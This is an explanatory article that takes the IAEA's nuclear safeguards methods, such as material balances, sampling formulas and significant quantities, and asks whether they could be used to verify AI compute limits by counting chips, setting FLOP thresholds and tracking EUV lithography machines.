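# Which layers of the AI hardware stack can be verified the way nuclear material is counted

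## How do nuclear inspectors count, and what are the layers of AI hardware?

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. People who want an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite safeguards as a precedent. AI also depends on physical things that an inspector might count: the machines that print chips, the silicon wafers, the chips themselves and the data centres that house them. Whether the precedent holds depends on how each of these can be counted. Nuclear inspectors count in two ways, and which one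 they use determines how small a theft they can hope to detect.

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors verify that a state is keeping the promises in its safeguards agreement. They look for diversion, which under the standard agreement means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they don't have to prove what the missing material was for. They offer credible but not absolute assurance, and they expect the risk of early detection to deter some states from diverting material.

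### Items and bulk material

The IAEA classifies all nuclear material as either items or bulk material. Material is in item form as long as it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, drums or other containers. A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal-clad rods that goes into a reactor as one piece and keeps its shape for years. Bulk material includes liquids, such as plutonium dissolved in acid, as well as gases and powders. Fuel pellets and other small pieces also count as bulk material if they are not identified individually.

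Sites are divided into the same two categories. In an item facility, all the material is kept in items that stay intact while they are there. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Inspectors use item accountancy at these sites, which means they count the objects, read their identities, test with radiation instruments whether an object holds what the records show, and check that nobody has opened it. Bulk handling facilities include enrichment plants (which raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235), fuel factories and reprocessing plants (which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium). At these plants, inspectors need bulk accountancy, also called a material balance. They measure what enters, what leaves and what remains, and check whether the figures agree.

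A solid object can still count as bulk material. Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Considerations for Coated Particle Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2022) covers a fuel made as hand-sized spheres, or pebbles, each containing thousands of coated uranium grains. The Argonne researchers expect inspectors to treat pebbles as bulk material, though inspectors may count a canister of pebbles as an item. The same uranium changes category when somebody puts it in a numbered can and closes the lid. A single plant can therefore need both methods, and the IAEA may divide it into several "material balance areas" with separate accounts, such as one for the hall where workers handle powder and another for the hall where they assemble finished fuel.

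One equation serves for both kinds of area. The quantity it yields has the name material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is the sum of all additions, Y is the sum of all removals, and PE is the stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

If a store starts the year with 1,000 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships 60, its books should show 980 at the end. If inspectors find 979, either an assembly is missing or a clerk has made a mistake. The material unaccounted for (MUF) in an item area should be zero, and any other figure must be investigated.

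Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium in its tanks, takes in 300 kg and ships 290 kg. The books show 510 kg. At the end of the year the operator measures 504 kg, which leaves a MUF of 6 kg, and there may be nothing wrong. Every figure in this balance comes from measurements, such as the volume in a tank and the concentration in a sample drawn from it, and every measurement has an error. Some plutonium also clings to pipes, filters and the walls of equipment. Operators mostly estimate this "hold-up" from models because they cannot get at it. In some years the errors run the other way and the plant appears to have gained material. A bulk plant whose MUF was exactly zero year after year would be suspicious. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as measured discards, that an operator could use to adjust the MUF to a convenient value if nobody verified them.

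For bulk material, inspectors compare the material unaccounted for (MUF) with the amount that measurement errors alone would produce. Statisticians combine the errors of all the components into one standard deviation, sigma-MUF. A MUF of 6 kg is unremarkable if sigma-MUF is 4 kg but very serious if it is 1 kg. The IAEA traditionally sets the threshold at two or three sigma, depending on how many false alarms it is willing to investigate.

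### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors also need to know how large a theft to look for. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. The IAEA also uses the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The table lists the IAEA values for the main materials.

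| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide, nitrate or fresh mixed fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

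The times assume that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process on dummy material, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts. They leave out transport and final assembly. They determine how often inspectors must visit, because inspectors who checked a vault of plutonium metal once a year could arrive eleven months after the metal had been made into a weapon. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), which is critical of the system, describes the working standard for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium. Inspectors are supposed to detect an abrupt diversion within one month and a gradual one within a year of its start.

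These quantities are conventions, and people have disputed them. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory body to Congress, noted in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the US Department of Energy regards 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, as hypothetically enough for one device. It added that this does not quite mean the threshold should be 4 kg, because the threshold allows for processing losses. Everything that follows depends on the number chosen, and an AI inspectorate would have to choose its own in units of computing power.

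### Checking items by sample

A large store may hold thousands of assemblies under water, so inspectors draw a random sample instead of measuring every assembly at each visit. In *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, IAEA statisticians Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016) describe the agency's historical rule as zero-defect sampling, in which the sample passes only if it contains no defects.

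How big must it be? Let N be the number of items in the store and n the number that inspectors check. Let d be the number of items a diverter has to empty in order to collect the goal quantity, normally one significant quantity. The chance that the first emptied item escapes the sample is (N − n)/N, which is 1 − n/N. If it does escape, the chance that the second escapes too is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is almost the same number when N is large. Multiplying d such factors gives

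chance of missing all d items ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Now let b be the chance of a miss that the inspectorate is prepared to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to b, taking the d-th root and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up to the next whole number

The derivation's only approximation is treating all the factors as equal, which barely changes the result. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation never requires more checks than the formula, and requires at most three fewer in any case that matters for safeguards.

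Suppose the store holds 1,000 spent-fuel assemblies with about 4 kg of plutonium in each. A diverter needs two of them to get 8 kg, so d is 2. For a 90% chance of detection, b is 0.1 and its square root is 0.316, so n is 684. Inspectors must therefore check more than two thirds of the store to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of two assemblies. The IAEA commonly uses low, medium and high verification levels, which correspond to detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. The same store needs 293 checks at the medium level and 106 at the low level.

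The Office of Technology Assessment made a reasonable case that even a low chance of detection, such as a one-in-five chance of catching the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium, may deter a government from cheating. If the chance of detection is 10%, a diverter can be no more than 90% confident of getting away with it, and a government considering a breach of the treaty may want better odds. Nobody can measure how much better the odds would have to be. The argument is a reason not to dismiss low detection levels, but it gives no reason to think they are sufficient.

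The share of the store that needs checking does not depend on the size of the store. With 10,000 assemblies, the high level would take 6,838 checks, again 68%. But the share depends heavily on d. If each item held only 0.8 kg of plutonium, the diverter would have to tamper with ten of them, and inspectors would need only 206 checks in a store of 1,000. If the true threshold is 4 kg, one of these assemblies would be enough for the diverter, and inspectors would need 900 checks. Verification by sampling therefore takes far fewer checks when each object carries a small part of the goal quantity than when each carries all of it.

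All this takes for granted that an inspector who picks a defective item recognises it. The IAEA distinguishes defects by how much has gone:

- A gross defect is an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing, such as a dummy assembly in place of a real one.
- A partial defect is an item in which some fraction of the material remains.
- A bias defect is an item from which somebody has taken only a small fraction.

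A diverter can take less from each item by taking from more items. Removing half the rods from each of four assemblies yields the same 8 kg as taking two whole assemblies. With four defective assemblies in the store, a sample of 438 would have a 90% chance of including at least one, but inspectors would need an instrument that can tell a half-empty assembly from a full one. If the theft were spread over the entire store, it would come to 8 grams per assembly, or 0.2% of the contents. Every sample would then contain a defect, but hardly any instrument could detect it. Nobody could secretly remove 8 grams from each of a thousand sealed fuel assemblies, though doing this with drums of powder is less implausible. Inspectors therefore split the sample between methods, using many quick measurements to find gross defects and a few slow, precise ones to find bias defects.

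The detection probability depends on both the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of recognising it. If the instrument in the example recognised an empty assembly only 80% of the time, and independently each time, the 684 checks would deliver a detection probability of just under 80% rather than 90%. In practice, the chance of recognising a defect is hard to determine. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), a study by researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory, the IAEA and other institutions, simulated inspections with realistic instrument errors. Without the usual assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every item, the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements turned out to be complicated. The 20, 50 and 90% figures are therefore best read as settings for choosing a sample, and the detection probability an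 inspection achieves may be lower.

### Closing a balance on tonnes of plutonium

The hardest case in nuclear safeguards is a commercial reprocessing plant. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium, since spent fuel is about 1% plutonium. The IAEA's expected measurement error for closing a balance is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, and 25% for separately stored waste. At 1% of 8,000 kg, sigma-MUF at such a plant is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues quote this calculation from Shirley Johnson's *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009). Johnson had run the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho.

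A loss of one sigma is still much too small for the balance to show reliably. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the inspectorate accepts a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, it must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 sigma. If someone diverts an amount L, the measured MUF scatters around L instead of around zero. For the MUF to exceed the threshold 95% of the time, L must be another 1.645 sigma above it. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore about 3.3 sigma. At 80 kg per sigma, that is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant with the same input, which corresponds to a sigma of about 75 kg.

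To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, sigma-MUF would have to fall to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the yearly throughput. The expected value is about thirty times higher. Kuperman and colleagues noted that it was 1% in both 1990 and 2001, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists the same figure.

### The dispute over large plants

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman conclude from such figures that safeguards at these plants "cannot come close" to their stated goal, and that governments should hold off on building more. External advisers to the IAEA had recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with fewer than 5% false alarms. The agency acknowledged that it could not meet this standard for a single significant quantity. It adopted a looser goal based on what the instruments of the time could do, which the critics see as fitting the standard to the safeguards.

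Two cases from Japan support the statistics. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Measurements of that powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is more than a significant quantity, so inspectors could not confirm the explanation even if it was right. The operator eventually spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the boxes, and by late 1996 had reduced the MUF to below 10 kg. At the older reprocessing plant nearby, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative gap of 206 kg between the plutonium thought to have arrived in spent fuel and the plutonium measured after separation. Officials later offered explanations for all but 59 kg of it.

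The THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England is a more telling case, because material there really had left its place. A broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a closed cell, and the leak went on for about eight months before anyone noticed an anomaly. Four years earlier, the operator and the European inspectors had jointly described the plant's rapid accounting system as fully operational. The plant's own safeguards accountants were the first to notice the problem. The safety detectors had missed the leak, and several of them were out of order. Accountancy did detect the loss, but far too late for a material with a conversion time of weeks.

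None of these was a diversion, as far as anyone knows. They show that an accounting gap of several bombs' worth of material can go unresolved for months or years at plants whose operators are not trying to hide anything.

The Office of Technology Assessment had already answered the statistical part of this argument. It wrote that critics imply a state could safely remove an amount equal to the measurement uncertainty, but a state could not rely on this because the error may fall either way and the state cannot know which. If it takes 80 kg in a year when the measurement would have come out 80 kg low anyway, the books will show 160 kg missing, which would be likely to attract attention.

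How reassuring this is depends on how much material is taken. With a sigma of 80 kg and the alarm line at 1.645 sigma, a loss of 160 kg would set off the alarm about 64% of the time and a loss of 80 kg about 26% of the time, which is a real risk for a state to run. A loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth, would set it off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Even losing 8 kg a year for ten years would raise the chance only to about 9% on the summed balance, generously assuming that each year's errors are independent. The Office's argument therefore holds for a large theft, but the critics are right about the theft of a single significant quantity, which the yearly balance is close to useless for detecting.

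The IAEA does not really dispute this. An abstract from its safeguards symposium, *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), states that at four large plutonium facilities in Japan standard accountancy "would not be sufficient to give high confidence" in timely detection. The agency holds that inspectors there do not rely on the yearly balance alone.

Its first answer is near-real-time accountancy, which keeps continuous records of the material in each part of the plant and closes the balance far more often than once a year. Inspectors have applied it in reprocessing since late 1990, according to an IAEA paper, *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*. Burr and colleagues report that large plants usually close a balance every 10 to 30 days. If the 8-tonne plant closed one every week, and the 1% error applied only to that week's 154 kg, then sigma would be 1.5 kg and the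 smallest detectable loss about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity.

That calculation leaves out the plutonium in tanks and pipes at the moment of closing. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a proper physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator can't take one every week and has to estimate the contents of running equipment from instruments. They cite a total uncertainty of 6% for the system that does this at Rokkasho. With 100 kg in process, that alone would add 6 kg of error. Near-real-time accountancy is also much less effective against slow theft than against abrupt theft. A thief who takes 8 kg over a year needs only about 150 grams a week, a tenth of even the optimistic weekly sigma. Adding the weeks together gives something like the yearly balance again, because a wrongly calibrated tank is wrong in the same direction every week and repeated measurements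 don't average out that error.

The second answer is containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, vessels and containers that prevent anyone from reaching the material unnoticed. Surveillance means watching, mostly by camera. Inspectors also use seals, which show whether someone has opened a container but don't prevent it. Passive seals carry a unique number and unique markings and break when removed. Active seals run a signal through a loop, often of optical fibre, and log each opening and closing. Together, these measures preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which means they can be confident that something they measured earlier is still the same thing with the same contents.

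Sealing a store of items saves a great deal of work, because inspectors can check the seal instead of measuring every object again. It also stops a state from lending material from one site to another so that inspectors count it twice. A broken seal proves little by itself, so inspectors respond by measuring the contents again.

In a reprocessing plant, seals and cameras can guard the pool where spent fuel waits, the store where the product goes, and some tanks between them. Kuperman and colleagues object that much of the rest is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that no camera can cover. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, describe what the IAEA did about this at Rokkasho. From 1988 to 1992, more than fifty experts from five countries, the European Commission and the agency worked out what a plant of that size would require. The agency then identified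 nearly a hundred vessels as relevant to safeguards. Inspectors watched the calibration of the important ones, traced the critical pipe runs, and rechecked a random selection of equipment just before workers permanently closed the cells. The operator also built a full copy of the tank in which the plant first measures its dissolved fuel, to study its behaviour. Much of this still came late. The operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the agency had not known early enough what to ask for.

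These measures make a secret withdrawal harder, since the diverter must defeat the cameras and flow monitors as well as the ledger. An inspectorate can say that its balance would reveal a loss of 263 kg with 95% confidence, but it has no comparable figure for the chance that the monitoring data would reveal a tampered valve. The two sides therefore still disagree about how much the additional measures are worth. This dispute does not arise for a store of sealed assemblies, where the expected discrepancy is zero and a shortfall in the count means an object is missing.

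### Correct and complete

Every calculation so far starts from the state's own list. Inspectors sample from the N declared items, so they cannot select an assembly that was never listed. A material balance has the same weakness. Plutonium made and kept off the books enters neither side of the equation, so it does not change MUF.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is there in the amounts declared, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state declared everything. For decades routine safeguards dealt almost entirely with correctness. After the discovery of undeclared programmes, especially Iraq's, the IAEA began in 1993 to look for ways to test completeness. This led in 1997 to a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states report on more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places.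 Environmental sampling has also become more important since then. Inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium that should not be there.

For the IAEA to state that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, both agreements must be in force and the agency's evaluation must have found no sign of undeclared material. The statement depends on analysts' judgement, and there is no formula for completeness as there is for sample size. Even if everything a country declares is correct, that does not make up for material it left out.

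### From lithography machine to model weights

The AI chain begins with the lithography machine, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A chip factory repeats this step for each layer, etching and coating the wafer in between, over a period of months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies, each one chip's worth of patterned silicon, with a few dozen per wafer for the largest AI chips. After testing, workers saw the wafer apart and discard the faulty dies. A packaging plant mounts the good dies and stacks of memory on a base that supplies power and connections, producing the packaged chip that a customer buys. Server makers fit several of these chips into one machine, and data-centre operators network thousands of chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, into a cluster that can work on a single job. The job that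 matters most here is training, which uses an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the numbers inside an AI model, called weights, until the model does its task well. The weights leave the cluster as a file that anyone with read access can copy.

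## How much computing power would be a significant quantity?

Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount a year after a theft as on the day itself. Computing power has no fixed amount of this kind. Developers state the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a chip in a crate performs none. Somebody has to run the chips for a while before they add up to anything:

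FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on a real job, where it often has to wait for data.

The nuclear system sets its significant quantity and its conversion time separately. In the equation above, chips and time multiply, so once an inspectorate fixes the total computation it wants to prevent, the time between inspections determines how small a loss of chips it has to notice. If it inspects once a year instead of every month, it has to notice a loss one twelfth the size, because the missing chips would have twelve times as long to run.

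### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Two laws already use totals of this kind. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scored well). The total also includes integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

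Both laws are in force. The EU provision has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's law is less secure because two draft federal bills would override state AI laws. One is a House draft from June, which would do so for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and the other is a Senate draft from September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In late October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still listed California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted such laws.

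Developers may cross either threshold, but those who do take on duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends this use of thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that might be high-risk and examine them more closely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also bar any site outside the monitoring system from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre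 chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. No government has adopted the draft, and its authors call their numbers guesses.

The hardware limit depends on the training limit and a judgement about time. With 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and his co-authors consider two years long enough to make a secret run somewhat impractical. If they had thought a state would wait eight years, the same reasoning would have led to a limit of four chips.

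*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for verifying uses of computing that involve thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. This scale defines what the methods would cover and is not a proposed limit. Rules at that scale could reach frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller users. The paper adds that even a perfectly verified limit needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the danger.

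### From operations to chips and days

A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an H100 on 16-bit numbers, delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, or about 3.46 × 10^19 a day. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 289,000 chip-days. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would need to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Chip-days | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
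|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28,900 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289,000 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Baker and colleagues chose a scale of 3,000 chips running for three months. That is 270,000 chip-days, or close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Suppose a state could take at most 10,000 chips from its declared sites at once. To catch the theft before the chips finished a run that reached the threshold, inspectors would have to visit about every nine months if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, and every month if it were 10^25. Monthly inspection is also the nuclear standard for separated plutonium. At 10^24, inspectors would have three days, so continuous monitoring would have to replace periodic visits.

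The same calculation can start from the visit schedule and give the number of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect. For a threshold of 10^25, that number is about 9,600 with monthly visits, 3,200 with quarterly visits and 800 with yearly visits. For 10^24, each number is a tenth as large. These figures favor the inspectors because they assume that discovering the theft on the day the run finishes is soon enough. If governments need a month to react, inspectors who visit monthly must be able to detect a loss of about 4,800 chips.

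A patient state could take fewer chips, because developers save their progress during a run and can add chips later, so the computation accumulates. A state that removed 100 chips every month would pass 10^25 FLOP in the fourteenth month, having taken 1,400 chips in total and never close to 9,600 in one month. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up every small shortfall instead of waiting for a large one. This is at least possible with chips, which inspectors can count, because a shortfall of 100 would not be measurement error.

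Chips are also still usable after the run, unlike plutonium in a finished bomb. A state could remove 10,000 chips the day after a quarterly count, complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and return them all two months before the next count, when inspectors would find none missing. Inspectors who count at intervals therefore need seals or cameras between visits, or intervals shorter than the run.

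The threshold largely determines how much work inspectors have. Suppose they visit a declared stock of 100,000 chips every month, want a 90% chance of detection, and recognise any dummy chip they check. The IAEA's sampling formula then gives 24 checks per visit for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 239 for 10^24. Detecting the loss of 17 chips, one more than Scher and colleagues would allow at an unmonitored site, would take about 12,700 checks. That is about 13% of the stock, compared with two thirds in the spent-fuel example, where two assemblies contained a significant quantity.

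These figures depend on assumptions about how well a diverter uses the chips. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 16 chips would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, whereas the treaty's drafters calculated two years. An inspectorate would be safer using the two-year figure, because the diverter chooses the number format. Doing so would divide every time in the table by 2.5.

### Does any quantity mark a weapon?

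Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear material in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a country's standing in the world. They say the value of AI rises continuously with performance, as with combustion engines or aircraft carriers. If they are right, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP is slightly more useful than one trained with slightly less, and no quantity of computing corresponds to having a nuclear weapon.

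One could reply that the nuclear figure is also a convention, and that inspectors have used it for decades even though critics think it is too high. An inspectorate needs a number to calculate sample sizes and plan visits, and a disputed number is good enough for that.

I would not take this reply much further, however.

The nuclear dispute is about a factor of two, and the threshold has a physical basis, since a chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a certain mass. The proposed AI thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has identified a comparable boundary in that range. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

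Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough in superintelligence might be an exception, with a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, so the objection is weaker against it than against a treaty meant to preserve a military balance, which would have no natural threshold. A treaty against superintelligence might have a real threshold, but its drafters don't know where it is. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained at that scale with 2025 methods to be safe. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that, and MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

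*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts, and learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. One such concept is the significant quantity, which requires negotiators to name an amount and a time. They need to do that anyway, but the evidence for the amount would be much weaker for AI than for nuclear material.

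### Thresholds that go out of date

The IAEA can keep its figure for plutonium for decades because the physics does not change, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year as developers improve their algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in 2025 would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 by 2027 to cover the same level of ability, and the number of missing chips that monthly inspections must detect would drop from 9,600 to about 1,100. In a little over four years, the required computation would fall by a factor of 100, which is the ratio between California's threshold and the treaty's.

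Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An inspectorate might get little warning of another such jump. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a trend much faster than threefold a year. The draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

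Legislators face the opposite pressure, to raise their thresholds. Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. A regulator who wants to single out the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, whereas an inspectorate that wants to prevent a specific dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve. California's legislature recognised this gap, warning in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

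Reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run pose a different problem, because a diverter can download an openly released model such as gpt-oss-120B, which already embodies about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it. This cap is hard to reconcile with the treaty's hardware limit, because on the drafters' own assumptions a single unmonitored site with 16 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

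A training threshold does not cover inference, the computation spent on running a finished model. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer on each problem. If a dangerous model already exists, the relevant quantity is the number of chips needed to run enough copies of it, and the conversion time is only the time it takes to load the file. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

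### Limits defined by capability

All these problems arise because FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. An inspectorate could instead base its limit on some measure of the trained model, such as its cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

This loss is related to FLOP, since researchers have long used scaling laws to predict it from the computation spent on a model's initial training. These laws hold only for fixed algorithms and data. A limit on loss would automatically account for better algorithms, because they would reach it with less computation. But it would not establish what a model with a given loss can do, and MIRI regards the figure as meaningless until somebody ties it to real abilities.

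The greater drawback of capability tests for an inspectorate is timing. Inspectors can count chips and hours before and during a run, but they can test a model's abilities only after the model exists, and they would need access to it and a set of texts that its developer had not used in training. MIRI would prefer limits on capability in principle but chose FLOP because a test after training may come too late. An inspectorate could still use capability tests to decide when to revise its FLOP threshold. If monitored runs of 10^23 FLOP began to match what runs of 10^24 had achieved a year earlier, the threshold would have to fall tenfold, as would the number of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect.

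## Can chip-making lithography machines be tracked as single items?

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, or reflects it off one, that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors project a smaller image of the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next die. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, says in the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

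The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 365, 248 or 193 nanometres, and the best, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The smallest printable feature is about 30 nanometres with DUV and 13 with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Makers of the most advanced chips use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for most of the others.

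### A few hundred machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Six of these were a newer type with larger optics, which ASML expects chipmakers to start using in mass production in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) estimated its 2026 capacity for the standard type at about 65 machines and planned to increase it by 30% for 2027.

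The number of EUV machines in use has to be estimated. DIGITIMES (2024) cited industry estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had more than 100 in 2023. TSMC put its share of the world total at 56%, which implies about 180 or more worldwide. Adding two years of sales gives at least 270 at the end of 2025, and this year's output should bring the total above 330.

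Tom's Hardware puts ASML's 2025 EUV revenue at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per machine. Each is roughly the size of a bus and weighs well over 100 tonnes. Only about half a dozen chipmakers run them in production, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron.

Item accountancy suits lithography machines very well. Each machine is a separate object that stays in one place for years, and the expected discrepancy between the records and the count is zero. Sampling would save almost no work. If the goal quantity is a single machine, the IAEA's formula requires 270 checks in a stock of 300 for a 90% chance of detection, so inspectors may as well visit all 300. They would then miss a theft only if they mistook a dummy for a real machine, which they could rule out by asking the operator to print a wafer with it.

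A state would also find it hard to borrow a machine between visits, although it could borrow chips this way. A crew would have to take the machine apart, ship it, rebuild it and recalibrate it, and the factory would lose its output in the meantime. Cameras could detect even such a move. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, so one camera per EUV machine would be a modest addition.

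Inspectors could also compare each state's declaration with the delivery records of ASML, which made every production EUV machine. Nuclear inspectors mostly lack this advantage. The comparison would test whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, since a machine that a state left off its list would still be in ASML's records.

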